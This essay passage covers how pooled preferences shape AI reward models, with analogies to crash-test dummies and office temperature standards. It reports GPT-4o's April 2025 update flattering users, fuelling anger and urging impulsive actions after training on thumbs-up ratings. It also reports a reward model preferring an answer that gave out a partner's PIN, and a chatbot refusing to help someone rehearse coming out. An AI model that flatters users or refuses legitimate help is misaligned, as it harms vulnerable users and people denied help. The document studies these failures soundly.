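Reward models may also judge an answer differently because of its dialect. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language (also called African American English). They started with 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them automatically with rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 models identified the better answer less often after translation, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drop was significant for 12 of them.

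In one example, someone asks for their partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave a refusal the higher score when the question was in mainstream English. When the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it gave the higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the dialect and how much to the translation. When Mire and colleagues compared the same text in both versions, every model scored the mainstream English higher than the automatic translation. But with 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Speakers of the dialect had rated one translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so odd spelling may account for some of the lost accuracy. The human texts are also an imperfect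 test, because most were social media posts with no prompt.

The reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher when the prompt had been translated into African American Language. This isn't clearly a disservice, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect. But scoring the unsafe answer higher because of how someone phrased the question would be a failure whichever dialect they wanted in reply.

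### Disagreement, noise and demographic labels

Demographic labels explain only part of the disagreement between annotators. In Ali and colleagues' study, people in the same group often disagreed about toxicity. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer who recruits ten more conservatives will therefore get a range of opinions. A pool that matches the census may still leave out people whose preferences have little to do with age, sex or race.

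Some of the disagreement may be carelessness. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for a way to check this in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 online posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and marked the words that led them to choose that label. They disagreed about nearly half the posts. In the test set, 43 per cent of these disagreements were only about whether a post was hateful or offensive.

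In most of these disputes, workers who chose different labels had marked many of the same words. The average overlap was 0.59, where 1 means identical words, compared with 0.57 for workers who chose the same label. They seem to have noticed the same things but used different thresholds, which would be unexpected if they were misreading posts or clicking at random. With three workers per post and no information about their backgrounds, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't tell whether the different thresholds reflected culture or personal habit.

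A classifier trained on the majority labels was about 80 per cent accurate on posts where the workers had agreed and 58 per cent accurate on posts where they had disagreed. Muhumuza and colleagues attribute the gap to majority voting, but they also scored the classifier against the majority labels. Three other workers might have reached a different majority on a disputed post, so any classifier would probably do worse on those posts.

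The classifier's confidence is a clearer problem. When it mislabelled a post that workers disagreed over calling hateful or offensive, its confidence still averaged 71 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a version that modelled individual workers. A moderator using it would have little sign that people disagreed about the post. But these were small text classifiers, and Muhumuza and colleagues only hypothesise that the finding extends to reward models.

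People may also disagree less than a forced choice suggests. In *Hidden Consensus*, 20 Malaysians marked each answer as acceptable or not instead of picking the best one. Three people judged three answers to each prompt, and for 79 per cent of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted more than one answer. Even a question about a date can have more than one reasonable answer. Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

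Participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers. If they had ticked answers independently at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had more than one majority-approved answer, so the 79 per cent doesn't show that each answer has its own group of supporters. It does show that people often accept several answers, in which case losing their favourite may matter little to them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

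A mismatch between a reward model and a survey does not by itself harm anyone. The studies described so far measured answers, ratings and scores, but did not follow users to see whether a poor match left them worse off. The evidence of harm in use comes from a different failure, in which a company gave too much weight to what users said they liked.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. In its first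 statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had already admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update because the trial had gone well. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that people in the trial were also more likely to return to the chatbot daily.

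The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are serious evidence of risk, but they don't show what the April update caused. The update was available for only a few days before OpenAI replaced it with a March version that had also been too flattering. The cases also can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway.

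Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, perhaps 5 to 15 per cent of the population, were among those most vulnerable to constant validation. Heavy users may also be at risk. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use could have harmed them, or people who were already struggling could have used ChatGPT more.

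OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The estimates describe users' condition, not harm from the chatbot, but they suggest why a trial could miss the danger. Among 10,000 ordinary users, about seven would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, too few to change the average rating much.

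The episode resembles the Pell Grant example in that pooled votes hid a small group with a lot at stake. But the students who needed the grant would have voted to hear about it, while someone with a growing delusion may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it. Recruiting more vulnerable people as annotators would not necessarily have helped, because their ratings would have recorded only what they liked at the time, and OpenAI needed to know how they were doing weeks later.

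### Preferences that developers may refuse to serve

Developers also have good reason to leave some preferences out. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale examined 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims. Nine of those responses contained at least one error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about the safety of Covid vaccines as propaganda. A reward model that fitted these choices more closely would be less truthful, although participants asked for truthfulness most often.

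That argument doesn't justify leaving out every unusual preference. A grieving person who wants religious comfort isn't asking the model to get a fact wrong or endanger anyone, so it is hard to see why a secular majority should decide the answer. Safety rules can also fail people with good reasons for an unusual request. One PRISM participant was frustrated when a chatbot refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Of the 11 per cent of participants who mentioned such rules, 65 per cent wanted them, 23 per cent opposed them, and the rest had mixed feelings.

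Clinicians who judged whether models had responded well to people in distress agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, according to OpenAI. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable responses from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, which it replaced as the default in August 2025. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI began letting customers choose the chatbot's personality.

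## Adding more reference people to a standard

OpenAI began giving different people different products when it let customers choose a chatbot's personality. A standard can also help people far from the target by requiring a single product to suit several reference people. US car-safety rules already require a car to pass with both a mid-size male dummy and a small female one. NHTSA calls this a "bookend" approach because the two dummies mark the ends of a range of occupants.

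### Why the worst result decides

To see how such a rule works, divide each dummy's reading by its limit. The car passes if

largest of (reading ÷ limit) over all the dummies ≤ 1

Suppose the readings are 95 per cent of the limit for the small woman and 60 per cent for the man. The carmaker gains nothing by lowering the man's reading further, because the woman's result decides whether the car passes. A max-min rule, which makes the worst-served group as well off as possible, would pick the design whose highest ratio of reading to limit is lowest. A pass mark is a weaker form of the same rule. It also depends only on the highest ratio, but the carmaker can stop improving the design once that ratio falls to 1.

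The limits determine who counts as worst served. If the woman's limit allows a 50 per cent risk of injury and the man's allows 20 per cent, a car can have equal ratios for both and still be much more dangerous for her.

Each extra dummy narrows the carmaker's options. In the earlier belt calculation, a steady force, taken here as 100 per cent, stopped the 78 kg dummy in 30 cm, and the stopping distance was proportional to weight. Suppose every dummy has to stop within 35 cm, to avoid the steering wheel, but over at least 20 cm, because a shorter stop would be too violent.

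| Dummy | Stopping distance at 100% force | Acceptable force |
|---|---|---|
| Small woman (49 kg) | 19 cm | 54–94% |
| Mid-size man (78 kg) | 30 cm | 86–150% |
| Large man (101 kg) | 39 cm | 111–194% |

A carmaker that tests only with the mid-size man can choose any force from 86 to 150 per cent. Adding the small woman cuts the range to 86–94 per cent. Adding the large man as well leaves no acceptable force. A single force works only if the heaviest person weighs at most 1.75 times (35/20) as much as the lightest, and here the ratio is 2.06. The carmaker would have to find more room in the cabin or fit a belt whose force varies.

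The same calculation supports the bookend approach up to a point. Any force that suits both the 49 kg and the 78 kg dummy also suits everyone between them in weight, so if weight were all that mattered, a dummy of an average woman would add nothing. That dummy becomes useful if an average woman's neck, pelvis or ribs respond differently from those of a man her size.

### A new small woman for frontal crashes

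NHTSA's newest female dummy, THOR-05F, represents a woman of the same 5th-percentile size as the Hybrid III small female, so it improves an existing reference person rather than adding a new one. The older dummy is largely a scaled-down man, while THOR-05F's designers used data on women's bodies where they had it. THOR-05F also has three times as many sensors, according to NHTSA's handout *THOR 5th Percentile Female*.

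NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes of the THOR-05F between 2015 and 2018. *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update* (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026) compares the current version with the Hybrid III small female on biofidelity, which is how closely a dummy's response matches a human body's. Researchers strike the dummy and human cadavers in the same way and score the difference between their responses. Lower scores are better, and NHTSA's target for the chest is a score below 2.

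| Body region | Hybrid III small female | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Lower limbs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The new dummy, THOR-05F, is better in every region, and by a wide margin in the chest, where the old one's readings are least reliable. But the evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. For the upper chest, NHTSA compared three tests of the dummy with data from six small female cadavers. For the lower chest, it used data from seven cadavers representing mid-size men, scaled to a small woman's size. The dummy's best chest score, 0.48 for compression measured from outside the chest, comes from this second comparison, so that score partly measures how well the dummy agrees with the kind of scaling it was meant to replace. NHTSA was still running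 whole-body sled tests in January 2026.

The chest was also the hardest part to make durable. The first version did well in the front seat in six full-vehicle crashes, three at 30 km/h and three at 56 km/h. Engineers then put it in the back seat on a sled at 56 km/h, with a belt that neither tightened at the start of the crash nor gave way under load. The ribs bent, sensors broke and some data were lost. NHTSA changed the chest's materials, shape and sensor positions, and updated three dummies between 2022 and 2024. When engineers repeated the sled test, there was no major damage, and distances between marked points on the ribs changed by less than 3 mm. The stronger chest is slightly less lifelike, scoring 1.5 instead of 1.4, but the added durability seems worth that small loss.

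NHTSA also needed different copies of the dummy to give similar readings, since inconsistent chest jackets had caused years of trouble with the Hybrid III. In 570 tests at four laboratories, the standard deviation of every measurement was below 10 per cent of its average. Upper chest compression, for example, averaged 35.3 mm with a standard deviation of 2.3 mm.

The legs may matter as much as the chest, given the large gap between women and men in foot and ankle injuries. The standard checks on THOR-05F include blows to the heel and the ball of the foot, and tests that roll the ankle inwards and outwards. NHTSA still has to set limits for the leg readings, and carmakers will have little reason to respond until those limits count in a test or rating.

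### From a published design to a required test

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy presented the dummy's design on 20 November 2025 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils Design*, 2025). NHTSA released the drawings and the manuals for assembling and checking the dummy. Other companies can now study the design, but no carmaker has to use it.

NBC News suggested otherwise in *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies*. The headline announced a requirement that did not exist, and the article described the dummy as representing the average woman in height and weight. *US redesigns female crash test dummy* (2025) correctly reported that the department would consider using the dummy in the star ratings once it had adopted a final rule. Consumer Reports welcomed the release and pointed out that NHTSA still had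 several critical steps to take.

NHTSA first has to add a description of the dummy to its regulations, and then decide which tests will use it. Humanetics' *US Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Confirms THOR-50M Final Rule* shows that the agency had planned to propose adding the description in September 2024 and then moved the date to May 2025. The agency does not appear to have published a proposal by early December 2026. At the start of 2026, it was still working on injury criteria, instructions for seating the dummy and crash tests in a range of cars. It also had to finish "out-of-position" tests, in which a dummy sits too close to an airbag.

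Future Transport News' *Design details finalised for first-of-its-kind female crash test dummy* expected the dummy to begin circulating in 2027 or 2028. It could take longer to enter the star ratings. In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA still hoped to meet or beat the dates on its ratings roadmap. But in August it proposed new dates, including a two-year delay to the updated crashworthiness ratings, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the notice. The public could comment until 16 October. It isn't clear how the new dates would affect THOR-05F.

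The delay may also hold up a simpler improvement. NHTSA's earlier plan, *Roadmap for Mid-Term Potential Updates to NCAP Evaluations*, included putting the existing Hybrid III small female dummy in the driver's seat for the frontal star-rating test, where only a male dummy sits now. Laboratories already have experience with this dummy.

An early version of a bill in the U.S. Congress gave the Secretary 15 days after enactment to add the male and female THOR dummies to the safety standards, but legislators later struck out that provision. Fifteen days would have been far too short to finish the injury criteria. Without those criteria, a laboratory can record THOR-05F's readings but has no sound basis for passing or failing a car.

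The wording of a future NHTSA rule will also matter. For the male THOR, Humanetics describes a planned "compliance option" that would let carmakers use the new dummy in place of the Hybrid III. If NHTSA did the same for the dummy representing a small woman, a carmaker could choose whichever version its car did better with, and the car could pass even if it would fail with the other.

### Side crashes

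WorldSID-05F, the corresponding dummy for side crashes, is further behind. In early tests, NHTSA found that its chest was not lifelike enough and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the artificial flesh. The first redesigned parts broke too easily. Engineers then tried a different rib material, which did well in computer simulations. The manufacturer was making the physical parts when NHTSA reported to Congress in 2026.

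The agency still has to test those parts, check that several copies of the dummy give similar results, and develop injury criteria before it can compare WorldSID-05F with SID-IIs, the small female side-impact dummy it uses now. NHTSA (2024) describes nine stages between the first idea for a dummy and its use in tests, so WorldSID-05F is unlikely to reach the last one soon.

### The average woman

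Both new dummies represent a woman smaller than about 95 per cent of women, so critics ask for one of average size as well. Vogel (2026), in the *Iowa Law Review Online*, recommends that NHTSA require THOR-05F in the star ratings and continue research on average-size female dummies. NHTSA has not decided whether it needs an average-size female dummy, and it is planning sled tests on female cadavers of that size partly to find out.

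Researchers in Sweden have gone further with rear crashes, which often cause whiplash, an injury to the soft tissue of the neck. NHTSA's head restraint rule includes an optional moving test for these crashes that uses the mid-size male Hybrid III dummy. Astrid Linder of the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute and two colleagues asked whether tests with a male dummy could fail to show that a seat protects women poorly.

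In *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, Linder, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) simulated a 16 km/h rear crash with average-size female and male dummies, testing each in seats from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Injury records had already shown that these seats protected women's and men's necks to different degrees. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, and the researchers concluded that results from one sex are not enough to understand how the other will respond.

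This is good evidence against relying on the male dummy alone, but it doesn't show that the new dummy can predict injuries in other cars. The researchers used only two seats, and picked them because they already knew the difference in injuries. A stronger test would rank more seats by the female dummy's readings and check whether the ranking matched women's injury rates. Linder and her colleagues also note that a minority of car models protect women relatively better than men, so a female dummy could not just replace the male one.

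An average-size female dummy is easier to justify for rear crashes than for frontal ones, where tests already use a small female dummy and a mid-size male dummy, one smaller and one larger than the average woman. NHTSA mentions EvaRID, an average-size female dummy for rear crashes that outside researchers have developed as a computer model and an early prototype. The agency plans more work on tools for predicting whiplash in women.

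### Computer models of the body

A human body model is a computer simulation that divides the bones, organs and soft tissue into small elements and calculates the forces on each one. Once researchers have a working model, they can change its age, weight or rib shape without building anything. Testing ten bodies in twenty crashes each would take ten designs and 200 wrecked cars with dummies, but a computer can run the 200 simulations overnight or over a few weeks, depending on its speed.

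NHTSA supports the Global Human Body Models Consortium, which has developed a model of an average-size woman. The agency's researchers have used such models to study how much injury risk varies among mid-size women, and which belts and airbags best protect the brains and chests of average men and women. In a study of ankle injuries, the researchers varied the crash speed and direction, the distance from knee to dashboard and the stiffness of the brake pedal. These would all be hard to vary separately in real crashes, and investigators often don't record them.

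Other NHTSA-sponsored researchers used CT scans to build statistical models of the rib cage and pelvis. They could then generate models of average-size women and men with differently shaped bones and calculate how bone shape affected the risk of injury. A physical dummy has only one rib cage, so tests with it can't show how this risk varies within a sex or size group.

The models still need data from human bodies. Researchers can't tell how accurate a simulated 75-year-old with obesity is until they have compared it with cadavers of similar people in similar crashes. NHTSA is collecting data for this purpose from women aged 70 and over and from women with a body mass index of at least 30, and is still extending the validation of its average-size female model. Regulators would also need a way to check carmakers' simulations, since a small change in the assumptions can change the result and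 there is no damaged car to inspect.

For now, it seems most sensible to use the models to search many bodies for those at greatest risk, then confirm the most important results with physical tests. That would help regulators choose reference people by their risk of injury instead of by convenient percentiles of height and weight.

### What extra dummies cost and how many injuries they prevent

AllMind AI's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming*, an automated summary of a news report, puts the price of one THOR-05F at over $1 million. This is the only figure available and may not be reliable. If a laboratory used each dummy for 200 tests, $1 million would come to $5,000 a test before repairs. The dummy also has to be checked, and Hutter and colleagues list 24 tests and 66 requirements for fully qualifying a THOR-05F for crash testing.

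A less obvious drawback of adding tests is that random variation makes a car more likely to fail at least one. Suppose a car compresses a dummy's chest by 31 mm on average and the limit is 34 mm. If the standard deviation is 6.5 per cent of the average, as it was for THOR-05F's upper chest, the car will fail about 7 per cent of the time by chance. If it has to pass five independent tests with the same margin, the chance of at least one failure is about 30 per cent. To bring that back down to 7 per cent, the carmaker would have to reduce the average to just under 30 mm. This is a real burden, but it also gives passengers slightly more protection.

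NHTSA's report to Congress contains no estimate of how many injuries either new dummy would prevent. Any estimate would have to start with the cars that pass with the old dummy and fail with the new one, because carmakers have no reason to change the rest. The agency plans to crash the same vehicle models with THOR-05F and the Hybrid III small female, which should provide the first good evidence. It is also building a test rig to look for belts and airbags that would protect women as well as they protect men.

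Until those results are in, nobody can say whether adding a dummy would be more useful than setting stricter limits on an existing one. Stricter limits are much cheaper, and Euro NCAP already uses them to allow for age. NHTSA intends to account for age in THOR-05F's injury criteria where possible. For side crashes, it is collecting data from small women aged 60 or over with poor bone quality.

### Several reference people in one room

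An engineer can apply the same method to temperature by calculating the predicted mean vote (PMV) for several reference people. In the earlier example of an office in winter, one group has a metabolic rate of 1.2 met and another 0.96 met. A PMV between −0.5 and +0.5 requires a temperature of about 19.4 to 23.9 °C for the first group and 21.9 to 25.3 °C for the second. A rule that protects both groups would allow 21.9 to 23.9 °C.

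| Room temperature | Dissatisfied at 1.2 met | Dissatisfied at 0.96 met |
|---|---|---|
| 21.6 °C | 5% | 12% |
| 22.7 °C | 6% | 6% |
| 23.6 °C | 9% | 5% |

The max-min temperature is 22.7 °C, where the two groups are equally dissatisfied. At this temperature, about one more person in a hundred is uncomfortable in the first group than at 21.6 °C, and about six fewer in the second. Even if the second group is only a fifth of the staff, the total number of uncomfortable people hardly changes. Adding a second reference person causes the majority very little extra discomfort here because the dissatisfaction curve is nearly flat around a PMV of zero.

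Adding a second reference person helps only if that person represents the group well. A standard that used a metabolic rate of 0.96 met to represent women could make offices too warm for them, since women in climate chamber experiments preferred almost the same temperature as men.

Researchers can instead estimate the metabolic rate from people's votes. In *Improving rational thermal comfort prediction by using subpopulation characteristics*, Kramer and colleagues (2017) did this at the Hermitage Amsterdam museum. They collected 1,121 responses on 35 days over a year, measured the indoor climate, and adjusted the metabolic rate until PMV matched the visitors' votes as closely as possible. The visitors were mostly elderly women, and the best overall value was 1.5 met. The fitted rates differed significantly between elderly people and other adults.

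Fitting the metabolic rate did not remove all of the formula's errors. Prediction improved substantially when Kramer and colleagues added a running mean of the outdoor temperature, but the model still underestimated how warm or cool people felt at the extremes. A fitted metabolic rate can also absorb errors in other inputs. If elderly visitors wore thicker clothes than the researchers assumed, for instance, the fit could compensate with a higher metabolic rate. The values are therefore useful for predicting comfort in that museum, but they do not measure how much heat elderly people produce, and an office would need its own survey.

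ISO 28803 explains how to apply existing standards on heat, light, sound and air quality to people with special requirements, including those with sensory impairments, paralysis or an unusual body size. It gives engineers a reason to ask who will use a building and how their needs differ, but it doesn't list a temperature for each condition. It is unclear how often designers use it. Someone designing an office before the company has hired anyone would know little about the occupants' needs.

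Even accurate reference people would leave most of the variation unaccounted for if the groups overlap as much as women and men do. Suppose preferred temperatures have a standard deviation of 1 °C within each sex and the averages differ by 0.4 °C. Giving women and men separate rooms, each at the right average, would reduce the total squared error by only about 4 per cent compared with one room at the overall mean. If the averages differed by 2 °C, separate rooms would halve the error. Adding reference people therefore helps most when the differences between groups are large relative to the differences within them.

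People also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, three age bands, three builds and two categories of disability already make 36 combinations. A car that passes tests representing a small young woman and a large old man could still injure a small old woman with obesity, whose combined risks may not be covered by either test. Simulations can include many such combinations, and carmakers can respond with belts and airbags that adapt to the occupant. But an office with a single thermostat can't suit both an employee who needs at least 24 °C and a colleague with multiple sclerosis who can't tolerate more than 21 °C.

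## Counting votes differently while keeping one model

When a car has to pass with two dummies, the worse result determines whether it passes. Chatbot developers could apply the same rule to groups of users. Everyone would still get the same model, but developers would train it for the group it serves worst instead of for the average user. Other proposals change how pooled votes become a training signal, without identifying the worst-off group.

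Suppose a chatbot can explain a diagnosis in three ways, and three groups of users rate each explanation from 0 to 10.

| Answer | 60% of users | 30% of users | 10% of users | Average | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 7 | 1 | 7.6 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 |

An average-utility rule picks A and the max-min rule picks C. Out of every hundred people, moving from A to B takes 2 points each from sixty and gives 4 points each to ten. Moving from B to C takes 1 point each from ninety and gives 1 point each to ten. Someone could reasonably accept the first trade and refuse the second, but max-min requires both.

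Group size affects the average-utility rule but not max-min. If the first two groups stay in a ratio of two to one, the average-utility rule switches from A to B once the third group makes up a quarter of users. Max-min would choose C even if the third group were one user in a thousand. But it wouldn't give that group everything it wanted. An answer worth 10 to the third group and 5 to the others would lose to C, because it would leave the others worse off than any group is under C.

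### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned this rule into a training method. Developers rarely know which annotators belong together, so the method sorts them by their choices. The developers decide how many groups there will be and start with one reward model for each. They assign every annotator to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most likely, refit each model to the choices of its annotators, and repeat until the assignments settle. They then train the language model to maximise

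(lowest average score among the groups) − λ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

In each round, the method identifies the group whose reward model gives the current answers the lowest average score, then updates the language model to raise that score.

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for training with a single reward. They compare the resulting model with one trained for a particular group alone, and show that the group's loss is at least

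constant × ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how far its preferences differ from everyone else's. The factor 1 − η also appeared in the thermostat example, where the minority's distance from the mean was (1 − *q*)*d*. But the result doesn't show that a better voting rule would close the gap. If two groups want different things, no shared model can match both of their tailored models, and that includes one trained with max-min.

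To measure the problem, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different tastes, then fitted one reward model to the combined data. The table shows how often the reward model identified the answer each group preferred.

| Majority : minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 : 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
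| 10 : 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the groups are split ten to one, the reward model is less accurate for the minority than a coin toss. Its overall accuracy, weighted by group size, is still 69 per cent, the same as with an even split, so a developer who checked only that figure would see nothing wrong.

The evidence that max-min fixes this is weaker. In a small test with GPT-2, 80 per cent of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive, long reviews, while max-min produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about tone, so positive, short reviews could satisfy both groups.

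A larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open language model, and three pairs of groups. The sorting step placed every simulated user correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model beat the original by each group's standards. The figures below are averages over the three pairs.

| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
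| Single reward, ten to one | 55.0% | 45.4% |

Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min model on equal groups, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. The second group's gain over that row is about 4 points, rather than about 12. With 50 test prompts, a 4-point difference could be chance. Real annotators would also be harder to sort into groups than GPT-4 following a written description, since people in the same demographic group often disagree.

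### When the worst-off group is small

If the groups are unequal in size, the smallest one has the fewest comparisons to train its reward model. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes and found that max-min came close to parity only once the minority reached about 20 per cent. With smaller minorities, max-min optimised for the right group but relied on a poor estimate of its preferences.

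Their remedy relies on the groups having something in common. Max-min fits a separate reward model to each group's votes, so the error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes from that group. If 1 per cent of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, its model learns from 100. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn one layer of features from all 10,000 comparisons and fit only a small set of weights for each group. They prove an error bound that depends on the total number of comparisons, which in this example would be ten times tighter if the constants were equal. The bound looks optimistic, because the minority's weights still have to be fitted to the minority's own votes.

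In one test, a small mathematics model answered school word problems. The majority wanted short answers, the minority wanted step-by-step explanations, and both groups wanted correct answers. The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of a model trained on the groups' true scores. A result of 50 per cent is a tie.

| Minority's share | Max-min | With shared features |
|---|---|---|
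| 1% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| 15% | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The claimed gain of "up to 20%" is the 20-point difference in the second row. Max-min did much better with a 1 per cent minority than with a 5 per cent one. Scarce data alone would produce the opposite pattern, so the results are probably noisy. With minorities of 15 and 20 per cent, plain max-min did best. On film reviews, sharing features helped at every size, but by only 0.8 to 7.5 points. The method seems worth trying for groups under about 10 per cent that share some of the majority's wishes, as the minorities in both experiments did by design.

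Max-min also needs enough data to identify the worst-off group. In the analysis by Mukherjee and colleagues, the number of comparisons that guarantees this grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the groups, so halving the gap multiplies the number by sixteen.

### Putting groups on one scale

Max-min has to compare one group's scores with another's, but a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, because adding the same number to all of its scores changes none of its predictions. Suppose the first group's reward model in the diagnosis example gives A, B and C scores of 1, −1 and −2 instead of 9, 7 and 6. The differences are the same, so it predicts the same votes. But the lowest scores A, B and C get from any group are now 1, −1 and −2, so max-min picks A, the majority's favourite.

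A tiny group could decide the outcome in the same way if its scores happened to be low. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, warn that when one group's scores are always the lowest, training largely ignores everyone else. They correct each score *r* by subtracting

λ × log(average of e^(*r*/λ) over the starting model's answers)

This gives every group's scores a common zero, but it can't show that a point means as much to one person as to another, especially if some people choose more erratically than others.

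The developers must also decide how many groups to allow. If they allow only two, a small group with unusual wishes will probably end up inside a larger one and lose its protection, but with fifty, some groups may be a handful of people or an accident of the data. A developer could require a minimum size or combine the average score with the lowest one, though either choice would again make a group's size matter.

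Wang and colleagues also reduce the cost of max-min, which needs several reward models and repeated reinforcement learning. They train a separate language model for each group by any standard method and then merge the models. The merged model gives each answer a probability proportional to

*p*₁^*w*₁ × *p*₂^*w*₂ × …

where *p*₁ is its probability in the first group's model and the weights *w* add up to 1. Suppose one model gives two answers 90 and 10 per cent of the time and another gives them 20 and 80 per cent of the time. With equal weights, the merged model gives them 60 and 40 per cent of the time. An answer that one group's model almost never gives becomes rare in the merged model too, provided that group has some weight. A short optimisation finds the weights that satisfy the max-min rule. Wang and colleagues report results as good as or better than max-min training at much lower cost,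 although developers still have to train a model for every group.

### A comparison of aggregation rules

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared rules for combining groups' rewards in federated training, where each group keeps its data and returns only a reward for each answer. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, and a small model, Gemma 2B, had to predict which survey answers people would favour. The rules took the minimum, the maximum, the average or an adaptive mixture of the countries' rewards. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries that the model has matched poorly so far, but reverts to the average when the rewards are nearly equal.

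The table shows how well the model ranked the answer options in one of the tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average over countries | Worst-matched country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Srewa and colleagues conclude that the adaptive rule best protects the worst-served group, but the 0.61 they report in their discussion as that group's score is the average over countries. The worst-matched country scored 0.45 under the adaptive rule, slightly below its score under plain averaging. Most of the other differences in the study are also small.

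The minimum rule did not help the worst-matched country here. This may be because the researchers took the minimum separately for each question, so a different country's score could determine the reward each time. Chakraborty and colleagues instead average each group's score over all prompts and then train to raise the lowest average, which keeps training focused on one group. The countries may also have disagreed too little for the choice of rule to matter much.

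### Nash learning as a two-player game

Nash learning from human feedback starts from the share of people who prefer each answer to each other answer, and doesn't need groups or a common scale. These shares can form a cycle that no set of scores can represent. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

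Nash learning trains the language model to follow the best strategy in a game where two players each choose an answer. A player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's answer minus the share who prefer the opponent's. Always playing the same answer is a mistake here, because the opponent can choose the one that beats it. The best strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that the opponent can't exploit.

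| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice of | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Average share of comparisons won | 52.5% | 55% | 42.5% |
| How often RLHF gives it, if free to move | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| How often Nash learning gives it | 50% | 20% | 30% |

For example, against an opponent who always plays A, the Nash strategy plays B 20 per cent of the time, losing 30 points each time, and C 30 per cent of the time, gaining 20 points each time, so the losses and gains cancel out on average.

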